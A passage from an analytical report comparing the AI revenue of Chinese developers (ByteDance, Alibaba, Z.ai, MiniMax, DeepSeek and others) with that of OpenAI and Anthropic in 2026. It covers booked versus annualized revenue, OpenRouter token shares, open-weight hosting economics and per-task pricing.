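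Anthropic's growth had slowed by then. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes CNBC's figures for growth over the previous quarter: 132% in the first quarter, 144% in the second and about 47% in the third. October was stronger, with annualized revenue rising by about $10 billion, or 14%, to $81 billion. Two more months of 14% growth would take it to about $105 billion by the end of the year.

Anthropic discourages that kind of extrapolation, warning in the filing that growth in annualized revenue will slow, possibly sharply. By Ehsan's account, it also cautions that the figure can swing with holiday usage and may include money from customers it later finds have broken its usage policies. EconoTimes adds that the calculation relies on internal data that no outside party has verified. The match with booked revenue reduces this last concern for the months up to September, but there is no such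 check yet for October.

If Anthropic's annualized revenue were $81 billion and OpenAI's stayed at $40 billion, the American total would be $121 billion. Rhodium Group's Chinese total would be 8.8% of that, but this understates the Chinese share because the Chinese figures are from August or earlier.

### The ratio in booked revenue

For Z.ai, MiniMax and Anthropic, the comparison can be made in booked revenue for the same periods.

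| Measure | Z.ai and MiniMax together | Anthropic | Chinese pair as a share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked, 2025 | $184 million | $4.585 billion | 4.0% |
| Booked, first half of 2026 | $259 million | $16.286 billion | 1.6% |
| Annualized, Rhodium Group's figures | $2.4 billion | $65 billion | 3.7% |

The two Chinese companies fell well behind in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic was growing fastest, and made up most of the lost ground in the summer. Rhodium Group's figures date from after that recovery. Half-year accounts would have shown a gap more than twice as wide.

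Doing the same calculation for all seven Chinese companies takes some guesswork, because the five other than Z.ai and MiniMax don't publish booked revenue for the same products. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $24 billion to $25 billion in the early months of 2026, so it probably earned around $12.5 billion in the half-year. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion, which brings the total to about $29 billion. The seven Chinese companies would have needed $2.9 billion to reach a tenth of that, and Z.ai and MiniMax together earned less than $0.3 billion.

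The annualized revenue of the other five totals $8.3 billion, or $4.15 billion per half-year at the summer's pace. Their actual revenue from January to June depends on how fast they grew. In those months, Anthropic earned about half of what its later annualized figure would imply for six months, while MiniMax earned 29% and Z.ai 18%. If the five had the same ratio as Anthropic, the seven Chinese companies together earned about 8% of the American total. The share is 5% using MiniMax's ratio and 3.5% using Z.ai's.

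The upper part of that range seems more likely, because Alibaba is one of the two largest companies in the group and was growing more slowly than Z.ai. Alibaba's forecast of annualized revenue for the June quarter was already more than 60% of the figure it announced in August.

The gap is therefore still at least tenfold when measured by booked revenue. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic probably earned 12 to 20 times as much as the seven Chinese companies.

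## What other counts include and leave out

Company accounts can be used to check the revenue of only a few firms, but other counts of the industry's revenue provide a rougher check on the whole comparison. Epoch AI, an American research group, made its own count on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks after Rhodium Group's. It found that six Chinese companies were earning about $11 billion a year, or 10.5% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned.

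Stewart (2026) presents the study in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, as research on how Chinese developers make money when so many of them give their models away. According to 张, Epoch AI distinguishes five sources of income: consumer apps, API sales, custom systems for companies and governments, licence fees, and gains to the developer's other businesses. The revenue count is a small part of the study, much of which is about how few users pay and how little of the spending on open-weight models reaches the companies that trained them.

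### Epoch AI's figures beside Rhodium Group's

| Company | Rhodium Group, September | Epoch AI, October |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Kuaishou | about $0.4 billion | Not counted |
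| **Chinese total** | **$10.7 billion** | **$11.0 billion** |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $65 billion |
| **Chinese total as a share of the American total** | **10.2%** | **10.5%** |

The two totals are close partly by luck. Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek and Z.ai are higher by a combined $0.7 billion, but it leaves out Kuaishou, which lowers its total by $0.4 billion. For the six companies that both groups counted, Rhodium Group's total is $10.3 billion and Epoch AI's is 7% higher.

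Both groups give figures for eight companies, and the two sets of figures are identical for six of them. The researchers probably used many of the same sources, so the match is not strong evidence that the figures are right.

Epoch AI published the American figures on 27 August, before either study appeared. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put OpenAI at over $40 billion and wrote that Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Rhodium Group may have taken both numbers from Epoch AI, or both groups may have relied on the same press reports. Epoch AI used the $65 billion figure again in a comparison dated September, although Anthropic had reached about $71 billion by the end of that month. With the newer figure, the Chinese share in Epoch AI's count would be 9.9%.

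Rhodium Group and Epoch AI both used amounts that ByteDance and Alibaba had announced. For Moonshot and MiniMax, Rhodium Group made its own estimates, and Epoch AI's figures match them to the nearest $0.1 billion. Epoch AI may have copied the estimates, or both groups may have used the same leaks. If the $0.8 billion figure for MiniMax is too high, as the company's half-year accounts suggest, both counts contain the same error.

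Z.ai's $1.8 billion figure was also public before Epoch AI's study came out. China Money Network printed it on 18 September in a list whose other figures were Rhodium Group's estimates. DeepSeek is therefore the only company on which the two groups clearly disagree, and the only one for which Epoch AI must have used different evidence.

Unique Research's 2025 ranking of AI apps, which used a separate method, put OpenAI at $17 billion in August 2025, about 30% above the $13 billion that You and Bye give for the same month. An error of that size in either of Rhodium Group's totals would put the Chinese share somewhere between 8% and 13%.

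Such figures also go out of date quickly. In August, You and Bye wrote that every other specialist model developer had been below $1 billion a year "as of late 2025 or 2026". Less than six weeks later, Epoch AI put Moonshot and DeepSeek at about $1 billion each and Z.ai well above that.

### What the ByteDance and Alibaba figures cover

ByteDance and Alibaba account for $6.4 billion of each Chinese total, so the totals depend on which of their products the researchers counted. EconoTimes reports that the two companies' figures also cover cloud computing and related businesses, which contradicts 张's description of them as mainly MaaS sales.

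Alibaba's results show that Zhang is right, since the $2.4 billion in both counts is only about 8% of its cloud revenue. ByteDance has published less, but a figure based on July's consumption suggests billing by use.

张 also reports that ByteDance has since raised its 2026 target for MaaS revenue from $2.2 billion to $4 billion. Either the company expects steep growth in the last months of the year or the new target is itself an annualized figure.

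MaaS is only one way to sell AI from a data center. KrASIA's *Who leads China’s AI cloud race?* reported in October 2025 that some people in the industry objected when ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, claimed to lead the market based on MaaS use. They pointed out that such figures exclude customers who rent computing power and install open-weight models themselves. For example, if a bank rents chips from Alibaba Cloud to run a DeepSeek model, the rent it pays Alibaba isn't counted in MaaS sales.

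Alibaba publishes a broader figure, its revenue from "AI-related products". This was $1.824 billion in the June quarter, according to 张, and had at least doubled from a year earlier for the twelfth quarter in a row. Annualized, that is $7.3 billion. Replacing the $2.4 billion in Rhodium Group's Chinese total with this figure raises the total to $15.6 billion, or 15% of the American total. Because the business was doubling every year, the annualized figure for August might be nearer $8.7 billion, which would raise the share to 16%.

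Most of the extra $4.9 billion is presumably rent for AI chips, and some of that rent probably comes from other companies in the count. Rhodium Group says the leading Chinese labs are major users of the big cloud companies' computing power. If a customer pays Moonshot $100 and Moonshot spends $60 of it on machines at Alibaba Cloud, the two companies' combined sales are $160, but the customer has spent only $100.

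The same change would have to apply to American companies, where it would add far more. Anthropic's computing commitments for a single year total $70.7 billion, over fourteen times what the broader definition adds for Alibaba, and much of that money will presumably become revenue for American cloud companies.

### The companies missing from both counts

Neither count includes Tencent or Baidu, though Rhodium Group examined both companies' spending in the same study. Baidu is a sizable seller. KrASIA reported that Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance had each claimed first place in the Chinese market for AI cloud services by choosing a measure that favored it.

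Fortune found that at one point in mid-July 2026, six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach models from many companies through one interface, were Chinese. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Neither revenue count includes Tencent or Xiaomi. ByteDance and Alibaba, the two largest earners, had no model in the top ten, so a place in that ranking is a poor guide to revenue.

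Token shares give a rough idea of how much revenue is missing. 张 cites the market researcher IDC's finding that ByteDance's Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of the tokens that large models processed on China's public clouds in 2025. If revenue in July 2026 had been split in the same proportions, ByteDance's $4 billion would imply about $4.1 billion for the other clouds together. Subtracting Alibaba's $2.4 billion leaves about $1.7 billion for Tencent, Baidu and everyone else.

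The $1.7 billion estimate may be too high, because a good part of ByteDance's revenue comes from video, which probably earns more per token than text. But Alibaba's $2.4 billion includes applications as well as MaaS, which would leave more for the others. Tencent and Baidu would have to earn about $5 billion between them, more than ByteDance, to lift the Chinese share to 15% by themselves.

Leaving out Tencent and Baidu also affects a comparison that matters more to Rhodium Group's argument. China's expected AI investment is thirteen times the counted revenue, but the investment figure includes the two companies' spending while the revenue figure excludes their sales. If $1.7 billion were added to the revenue, investment would still be about eleven times as large.

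The American companies left out are larger. Google sells access to its Gemini models. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, and OpenAI records only its own share of those sales, so the $105 billion excludes Microsoft's share. The omission of Elon Musk's xAI matters less, since You and Bye list it among the developers earning under $1 billion before SpaceX acquired it.

The best starting point for an American total that includes such companies is an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View, which You and Bye cite. It put the entire generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026, and the total was approaching $200 billion by late August. Exponential View removed double counting, so if a programmer pays $20 for a coding tool whose maker passes $12 on to Anthropic, the estimate should include $20, not $32.

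OpenAI and Anthropic earn $105 billion of the $200 billion, and the seven Chinese companies Rhodium Group counts earn $10.7 billion. Some of the remaining $84 billion belongs to companies in Europe and elsewhere, and some to Chinese companies outside the count, but the American share must be large. If all $84 billion were American, the American total would be $189 billion, and the seven Chinese companies would earn 6% of that.

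### Earnings that reach other parts of the business

Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money*, an article by the LeadLeo Research Institute, argues that foreign AI developers sell subscriptions and API access, while Chinese ones rely on cloud platforms, project contracts and payment for computing. If so, a count of model sales will miss a larger share of China's AI revenue than of America's. Z.ai's accounts support this argument less well now than they did in 2025, because installations on customers' own machines fell from 73.7% of its revenue that year to 13.5% in the first half of 2026.

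The argument is stronger for Alibaba. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, says a thriving supply of open models creates demand for cloud computing, according to 张. A company that builds a service on a free Qwen model still needs machines, storage and a database to run it, and may well rent them from Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud also takes on large projects. In May 2026 it began working with Tongji Hospital on medical imaging and training models for research.

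Alibaba's growth rates put a limit on how much this indirect gain could be worth. Its cloud revenue rose 45% in a year to $7.1 billion a quarter, an increase of about $2.2 billion. Revenue from AI-related products at least doubled, which accounts for $0.9 billion or more of the increase. Even if AI had caused all the remaining growth, which is unlikely, the indirect gain over that year would be at most $1.3 billion a quarter, or about $5 billion a year.

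ByteDance's indirect earnings come from advertising, most clearly in the market for very short serial dramas that people watch on their phones. Seedance made these dramas much cheaper to produce. Producers released about 128,000 of them in the first quarter of 2026, according to 张, and more than 95% were made with AI. They had released about 33,000 in all of 2025.

Producers advertise on Douyin because so many dramas are competing for viewers. A studio may therefore pay ByteDance once to generate a video, which is AI revenue, and again to promote it, which is advertising revenue. An industry insider told 张's source that advertisers of AI-made dramas spent as much as 120 million yuan a day on ByteDance's platforms. At that rate they would spend about $6.5 billion a year, more than ByteDance's counted revenue from AI.

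That figure comes from one anonymous person and describes a peak, so the yearly total is probably well below it. ByteDance would also have earned some of this money without AI-made dramas, because some of these producers would have advertised dramas filmed with actors, and other advertisers would have bought some of the same slots. ByteDance's gain from AI is the extra advertising revenue that AI-made dramas brought in, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

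Small improvements elsewhere could be worth even more. ByteDance's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $120 billion, according to a September headline on Wallstreetcn. At that rate, if AI raised revenue by 1%, for instance by choosing better advertisements for each viewer, ByteDance would gain $2.4 billion a year, as much as Alibaba's entire contribution to the Chinese total.

But the same headline describes ByteDance as closing in on Meta, so a 1% improvement would be worth at least as much to Meta. Meta is also an example of an American company that a count of direct sales can describe badly. In the autumn of 2026 it released Muse Wonder, a model that competes with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and three days later it published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open. Patience (2026) notes in *Patience on AI* that Meta makes no money directly from either one. Any gain from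 them will have to come through its other products, which are funded mainly by advertising.

### How far the share moves

The table applies these changes to Rhodium Group's count. In the last two rows, the American total is the $200 billion estimate for the whole industry minus that row's Chinese revenue, so it counts every non-Chinese company as American.

| What the comparison includes | Chinese revenue | American revenue | Chinese share |
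|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group's seven companies | $10.7 billion | $105 billion | 10% |
| Tencent, Baidu and other Chinese clouds added | $12.4 billion | $105 billion | 12% |
| Alibaba's AI-related products in place of its model and application sales | $15.6 billion | $105 billion | 15% |
| Other Chinese clouds, Alibaba's AI-related products and ByteDance's drama advertising at its peak | $23.8 billion | $105 billion | 23% |
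| Rhodium Group's seven companies against the rest of the industry | $10.7 billion | $189 billion | 6% |
| Alibaba's AI-related products included, against the rest of the industry | $15.6 billion | $184 billion | 8% |

The 23% is not a serious estimate. It includes advertising revenue based on a peak day and a guess about Tencent and Baidu, probably counts chip rent twice, and makes no comparable additions for the American companies. Even with all these additions, the American companies still earn more than four times as much, which suggests that the tenfold gap does not come mainly from a narrow definition of AI revenue.

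The 6% and 8% are probably too low, because some of the rest of the industry is neither American nor Chinese. If only half of the remaining $84 billion is American, the American total is $147 billion, and the Chinese share is 7% on Rhodium Group's definition and 11% with Alibaba's AI-related products included. Counting more revenue on both sides therefore keeps the result close to a tenth, though the $200 billion estimate is too rough to show whether the true share is slightly higher or lower.

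The critics are right that 10% is a poor measure of what AI is worth to ByteDance and Alibaba. But a wider count would not necessarily show a much smaller gap between the countries, because it would also have to include what Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon earn from AI through advertising and cloud computing. Those gains are at least as hard to separate from the companies' other income.

Advertising and cloud income matters to Tian and Wright's question because ByteDance can buy chips with money from Douyin. They account for it elsewhere in their study, where they examine the total cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu and say that income from outside AI can cover part of the shortfall. Adding that income to AI revenue too would count it twice.

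## Who is paid when an open-weight model is used

Chinese models are well ahead of American ones on OpenRouter, a model marketplace whose token counts are a widely quoted measure of use. They handled more than half of its tokens in early November 2026. Yet Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese developers earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. This is partly because open-weight models are cheap and much of the money spent on them goes to companies other than their developers. OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market.

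### The Chinese share of tokens

Chinese models first overtook American ones on OpenRouter in late February, according to *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (2026) by CGTN, China's state broadcaster. MiniMax's M2.5 led that week with about 1.7 trillion tokens. By 8 November, Chinese models had led for 28 straight weeks. That streak began at the end of April, so American models must have regained the lead at least once in between.

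*狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), from the technology desk of the news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), gives a total of 210 trillion tokens for the week of 2–8 November. Chinese models handled 116 trillion of them, or 55%, including 53 trillion handled by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

These national shares are rougher than they look. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) gives 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19.0 trillion for American ones, out of 172 trillion for 5–11 October, which leaves 66 trillion assigned to neither country. The growth rates are odder still, because they imply that Chinese and American models together gained 32 trillion tokens in a week when the whole platform gained only 6 trillion.

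The most likely explanation is that National Business Daily, the newspaper Chu cites, added up only the models near the top of the ranking, and that the list changed from week to week. The five leading Chinese models make up 94% of the newspaper's Chinese total, which is consistent with this explanation. If so, the true Chinese share is probably higher than the published one, because some of the unassigned tokens must also come from Chinese models.

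### What those tokens are worth

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models, most of the popular ones Chinese, rose from 31% of tokens at the start of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, so they brought in roughly ten times as much per token as open-weight models.

AI agents account for much of the increase in tokens. An agent working on a program resends the same instructions and files to the model at every step, and OpenRouter counts them each time. Hosts charge far less for text the model has recently processed. In October the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 in a request from a person. A job of 100 agent requests of that size would use 8.6 million tokens and cost about a dollar at the average price for agent requests in early November.

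Between early January and late November, the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 52-fold, while customers' spending rose 8.4-fold. Other tokens were free, so they raised a model's ranking without producing revenue for anyone.

Customers also spend little through OpenRouter. In November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens and 54% of spending. In the week of 9 November, the platform handled 182 trillion tokens, and those used by agents cost an average of $0.12 per million. These figures imply total spending of about $32 million a week, or $1.7 billion a year. Sacra, a research firm that studies private companies, estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's own annualized revenue was $140 million in July. If all of that came from the commission of roughly 5% described in Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, customers were spending $2.8 billion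 a year. Either total is less than 3% of OpenAI and Anthropic's $105 billion.

OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either. They chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching between models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than a company with a contract for Claude. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) describes a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies, conducted by the polling firm Morning Consult for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Open models handled 19% of the tokens those companies used, far below their share on OpenRouter, and received only 4% of the companies' spending on models, down from 6% a year earlier. Chinese models got 89% of that 4%, or about 3.6% of all spending on models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and so has an interest in closed models doing well, but OpenRouter's data also show open models receiving a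 smaller share of spending than of tokens.

Most use in China doesn't pass through OpenRouter. On 5 November DeepSeek said its agent software, DeepSeek Harness, was using about 92 trillion tokens a day, three times OpenRouter's daily total. ByteDance's Doubao models had reached 180 trillion tokens a day by June. OpenRouter's ranking therefore leaves out most use of Chinese models and most of the money spent on American ones.

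### Following $100

Suppose a company spends $100 on Claude. If it buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic receives the $100 and pays for the computing out of it. If it buys through OpenRouter, OpenRouter keeps about $5 and passes the rest to whoever runs the model. A cloud partner such as Amazon may also keep a share. But nobody can sell Claude without Anthropic's agreement, so Anthropic earns something from every sale.

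If the company switches to an open-weight model and buys it from the developer, the payment takes the same route, but the bill is smaller. Lindy, a San Francisco startup with 25 employees, replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4 as its default model in June. Its monthly API bill had exceeded its payroll. 凤凰网科技 reports that Lindy's model costs then fell by about 95%, which would reduce the $100 to $5. If Lindy bought from DeepSeek through OpenRouter, DeepSeek would get about $4.75 of that.

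But Lindy pays the $5 to Atlas Cloud, a company that runs DeepSeek-V4 for its customers. Atlas Cloud keeps the full amount, which also has to cover its machines and electricity. Anthropic has lost $100 of sales, but neither DeepSeek nor any other Chinese developer has received any money.

Other companies run the model themselves. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 the default models for all its engineers, and it runs them on its own servers. Its AI spending fell by nearly half while its token use kept growing. Coinbase pays for hardware and for people to maintain it, but it doesn't buy access to either model. Its requests don't appear in OpenRouter's ranking because they never leave its systems.

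A developer can write a licence that entitles it to a share of a host's income, which Moonshot has begun to do.

When the developer of a model isn't paid for its use, the money may still go to another Chinese company. If a customer pays Alibaba Cloud for access to a DeepSeek model, the sale presumably counts toward Alibaba's $2.4 billion and so toward Rhodium Group's Chinese total. ByteDance may be earning money the same way, since in November it added the Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models to its Doubao office assistant.

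The Chinese total does not include sales by foreign hosts. Fireworks AI, a California company that runs Chinese open-weight models for large customers, has passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, according to an investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals*. That is as much as Moonshot earns and twice Rhodium Group's figure for DeepSeek, though Fireworks presumably earns some of it from other models and services. Its customers include Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool and has acknowledged training its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5.

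Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that releasing a model's weights lets its developer reach customers through computing capacity that other companies have already built. This matters more in China than elsewhere because developers there are short of chips. A foreign host's sale reduces the developer's revenue only if the developer had the machines to serve that customer itself.

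Still, some Chinese companies have kept some models closed. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reports that Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus and Z.ai released GLM-5-Turbo only as hosted services, because the companies needed to make money. The video generators Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 are also closed. In July, Seedance alone was earning about $1.8 billion a year, so a sizable part of the Chinese total comes from models that no outside host can legally copy.

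### GLM-5.3-Flash

Epoch AI used the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash to measure how quickly a developer can lose business to other hosts. The model had users before its release because Z.ai had offered it anonymously on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha. On 26 August, Z.ai listed it on OpenRouter at half price and published the weights. The weights have an MIT license, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This license allows anyone to sell access to the model without paying Z.ai.

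The table uses Epoch AI's figures as 张 reports them. The token volumes follow from Z.ai's share and the 17% growth in total use.

| | At release | 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| Competing hosts | 12 after one day | 26, of which 8 were cheaper than Z.ai |
| Z.ai's share of the model's tokens | 88% | 22% |
| All daily tokens (start = 100) | 100 | 117 |
| Daily tokens served by Z.ai | 88 | 26 |
| Daily tokens served by other hosts | 12 | 91 |

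Z.ai's daily volume for GLM-5.3-Flash fell by 70% in 20 days, while the other hosts' volume rose more than sevenfold. The model was becoming more popular, so customers were switching from Z.ai to other hosts of the same model.

Competition may not explain all of this. According to OpenRouter's page for GLM 5.3 Flash, Z.ai's 50% discount ended on 9 September, so its price doubled six days before Epoch AI's final count. Some customers probably switched to other hosts because of the increase. They could buy the same model elsewhere only because its weights are open, but a developer that kept its price low might have lost fewer customers. Epoch AI found that developers' share of tokens tends to be much smaller when they charge more than the cheapest host.

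Z.ai's revenue fell less than the number of tokens it sold, because the discount ended. If it sold 70% fewer tokens at twice the price, its daily revenue from the model on OpenRouter fell by about 40%.

This was a small part of Z.ai's business. The model handled 12.2 trillion tokens in the second week of October across all hosts on OpenRouter. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), which estimates each host's billings, gives effective prices that average about 9 cents per million tokens of typical use. At that price, the week's tokens would have cost about $1.1 million, or $56 million a year. A 22% share would be $12 million a year, less than 1% of Z.ai's annualized revenue. Vantage also estimates that GLM-5.3-Flash accounted for 40% of the tokens Z.ai served through OpenRouter but only 9% of what it billed for them.

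The case is good evidence that Z.ai can't keep customers for a cheap model once the weights are public. But Z.ai's total revenue was rising steeply in the same weeks, so the case is weak evidence that open weights are limiting that total.

### How much DeepSeek misses

Epoch AI also estimated that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models through OpenRouter, according to a South China Morning Post article that Sputnik's sister site InoSMI translated into Russian. 张 gives the same figure without saying that it covers only OpenRouter.

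A researcher can make such an estimate by multiplying the number of tokens each host serves on OpenRouter by the host's price, then comparing DeepSeek's amount with the total for all hosts. Neither article sets out Epoch AI's own calculation. The result would depend heavily on how many tokens were assumed to be input, output or repeated text, because hosts charge very different prices for each.

The 8% figure covers only OpenRouter. It excludes payments for DeepSeek's own products and direct purchases from its API, where DeepSeek is the seller. Dividing Rhodium Group's $0.5 billion by 8% would therefore give a wrong estimate of what the world spends on DeepSeek's models, at more than $6 billion a year.

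DeepSeek's own products also bring in little money for how much they are used. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the company had revenue of 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, or about $10 million a month. Rhodium Group's figure implies about $42 million a month. 凤凰网科技 reports that annualized revenue reached $1 billion, or $83 million a month, at the end of September, and Epoch AI gives the same figure. Either DeepSeek must have grown very fast over the summer, or the estimates are too high. Rhodium Group's and Epoch AI's figures could differ only because they are for different dates.

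Even if DeepSeek earned $1 billion a year, all of it from Harness, that would be only about 3 cents per million tokens. It also sells API access, so it must earn less than that from Harness, unless its revenue has risen a lot since September.

For Chinese developers as a group, the revenue lost on OpenRouter is modest. Open-weight models account for a little over a quarter of the $1.7 billion spent there each year, or about $450 million. If Chinese developers had collected all of that money, and none of it was already counted in their revenue, Rhodium Group's ratio would rise from 10.2% to 10.6%.

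Menlo estimates that the whole industry uses about 2.9 quadrillion tokens a month from open models, at an average price of $0.13 per million. That comes to about $4.5 billion a year. Chinese models would account for $4 billion of it if their 89% share among American companies held everywhere. Adding the full $4 billion to Rhodium Group's Chinese total would raise it to 14% of the American total.

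That is generous to the Chinese developers, because their revenue already includes part of the $4 billion, and customers might have bought less if outside hosts hadn't competed on price. The estimate leaves out companies like Coinbase, which pay nobody for model access, and there is no good way to guess what they would have paid. But unless self-hosting is very large, payments to other hosts explain only a small part of the tenfold gap.

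### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic have lost revenue

Chinese models could also narrow the gap by taking revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and handles bill payments, can see what its American business customers pay AI suppliers. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, publishes the results each month.

Ramp can't see which model a customer uses on a platform that offers many, so it counts customers that pay any such platform. Among businesses that spend money on AI, the share that pay one rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. It reached 6.4% in August. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* notes that these platforms also sell closed models, so the share of businesses using open ones is probably lower. But a company that runs Kimi on its own servers, as Coinbase does, may not pay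 such a platform.

In June, 96.4% of the businesses in this group also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. These businesses spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times the median for all businesses that buy AI. Ramp suggests that cheap models let these companies do more with AI, and that they aren't cutting back overall.

The few companies using these platforms may still account for much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two companies' revenue from Ramp's customers. If the heavy spenders on model platforms include many of that 1%, a partial switch by them could cost OpenAI and Anthropic far more than one would expect from 6% of customers. Lindy and Coinbase both show that a heavy user can reduce its spending sharply. Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software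 to lawyers, has moved document review from Claude to its own model, developed from Alibaba's Qwen.

The totals show no comparable loss so far. Ramp's customers increased their spending on tokens by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October. Anthropic's total annualized revenue rose about 14% that month, so Ramp's data clearly miss much of its growth, perhaps because Anthropic also sells abroad, through cloud partners and by subscription. YipitData, a market research firm, looked at nearly 3,000 small and medium-sized customers of Amazon's and Google's clouds, who together spent about $3 billion. It found no shift toward open-weight models and minimal spending on Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen.

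Competition can reduce revenue without taking customers, by forcing prices down. In the letter with its June figures, Ramp pointed to the absence of broad price cuts as a sign that the American companies weren't losing much business. The cuts began soon afterwards. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that, besides its 80% cut to Luna, OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and that Anthropic dropped a planned increase for Sonnet 5.

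Chinese models were probably one reason for the price cuts, but OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, and the causes are hard to separate. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million in the third quarter. If Chinese competition had caused all of that, the loss would be $2.4 billion a year, or a little over 2% of the American total. OpenAI's loss would add to this, though lower prices may also increase use and so recover part of the lost revenue.

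### Demand from outside China

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what they heard at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. Graylin says that Chinese customers pay for video generation but that text models and general assistants earn little in China. He calls international demand the "growth engine" for Chinese developers and says a rising share of their revenue comes from abroad, though he gives no percentages.

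This fits the startups better than the whole industry. ByteDance and Alibaba together earn $6.4 billion, of which only about $1.8 billion comes from the video model Seedance. The remaining $4.6 billion is at least as much as the four startups earn in total from all countries, by either Rhodium Group's or Epoch AI's figures. It must include a good deal of revenue from text models, and both companies sell mostly through clouds whose main market is China.

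Use of Chinese models in the United States has grown. 凤凰网科技 reports that their share of the tokens used by American companies rose from 4.5% in 2025 to as much as 46%, in line with the trend on OpenRouter. Dataconomy quotes OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, as saying that Chinese open-weight models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". Cynthia Zhang, the investor who gave Yicai Global the figure for Fireworks, expects revenue to move from closed models to open ones. Her investments in AI companies give her a stake in that forecast, but even she doesn't expect Chinese developers to match OpenAI and Anthropic soon.

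Foreign customers are also the most likely to pay another host instead of the model's Chinese developer. Many companies have legal or security reasons not to send data to China, and an American host lets them use the same model without doing so. Zhang's example of success abroad is Fireworks, an American company that keeps what its customers pay unless it has agreed to share it with the developer.

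The Chinese government could also restrict foreign sales. Graylin and colleagues cite reports from July that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to the country's most capable models, although the heads of the labs said they had felt no pressure to stop releasing weights. If such limits also stopped Chinese companies from selling API access abroad, the companies would lose that income at once, but foreign hosts could keep selling access to models they had already downloaded.

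## Prices, paying customers and profit margins

Chinese developers charge far less than American ones. A standardized task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on most of China's leading models and $0.50 to $1 on the best few, according to the Rhodium Group figures that 虎嗅网 reports. The same task costs $1 to $2 on the most expensive GPT models and $2 to $4 on the top Claude models. The Chinese figures include price increases made in 2026.

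These prices could account for most of the tenfold revenue gap, but they explain much less of the Chinese companies' losses, which come mainly from research spending.

### What a standardized task costs

Rhodium Group took these figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs each model through tests that include office work, programming and science questions, then divides the total cost by the number of tasks. The cost covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. A model priced at $1 per million tokens that uses 500,000 tokens on a task therefore costs as much as one priced at $10 per million that uses 50,000.

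Artificial Analysis published these results in June 2026:

| Model | Cost per task | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.04 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.99 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.78 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $3.25 | 60 |

The cheapest model also has the lowest score, so some of its attempts will fail. DoiT, which sells cloud-management software, suggests dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. The scores aren't exactly success rates, but using them as such gives a cost per solved task of about $0.09 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $3.18 for Opus 4.8. Opus would then cost 35 times as much per solved task, compared with 45 times as much per attempt.

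This adjustment leaves out the time people spend repairing failed work, which DoiT considers the larger cost. Two minutes of repairs by a programmer who earns $60 an hour would cancel the saving from using DeepSeek on one task. A business can therefore have good reason to pay for Claude even when a Chinese model could do most of the same work.

### How much of the gap is price

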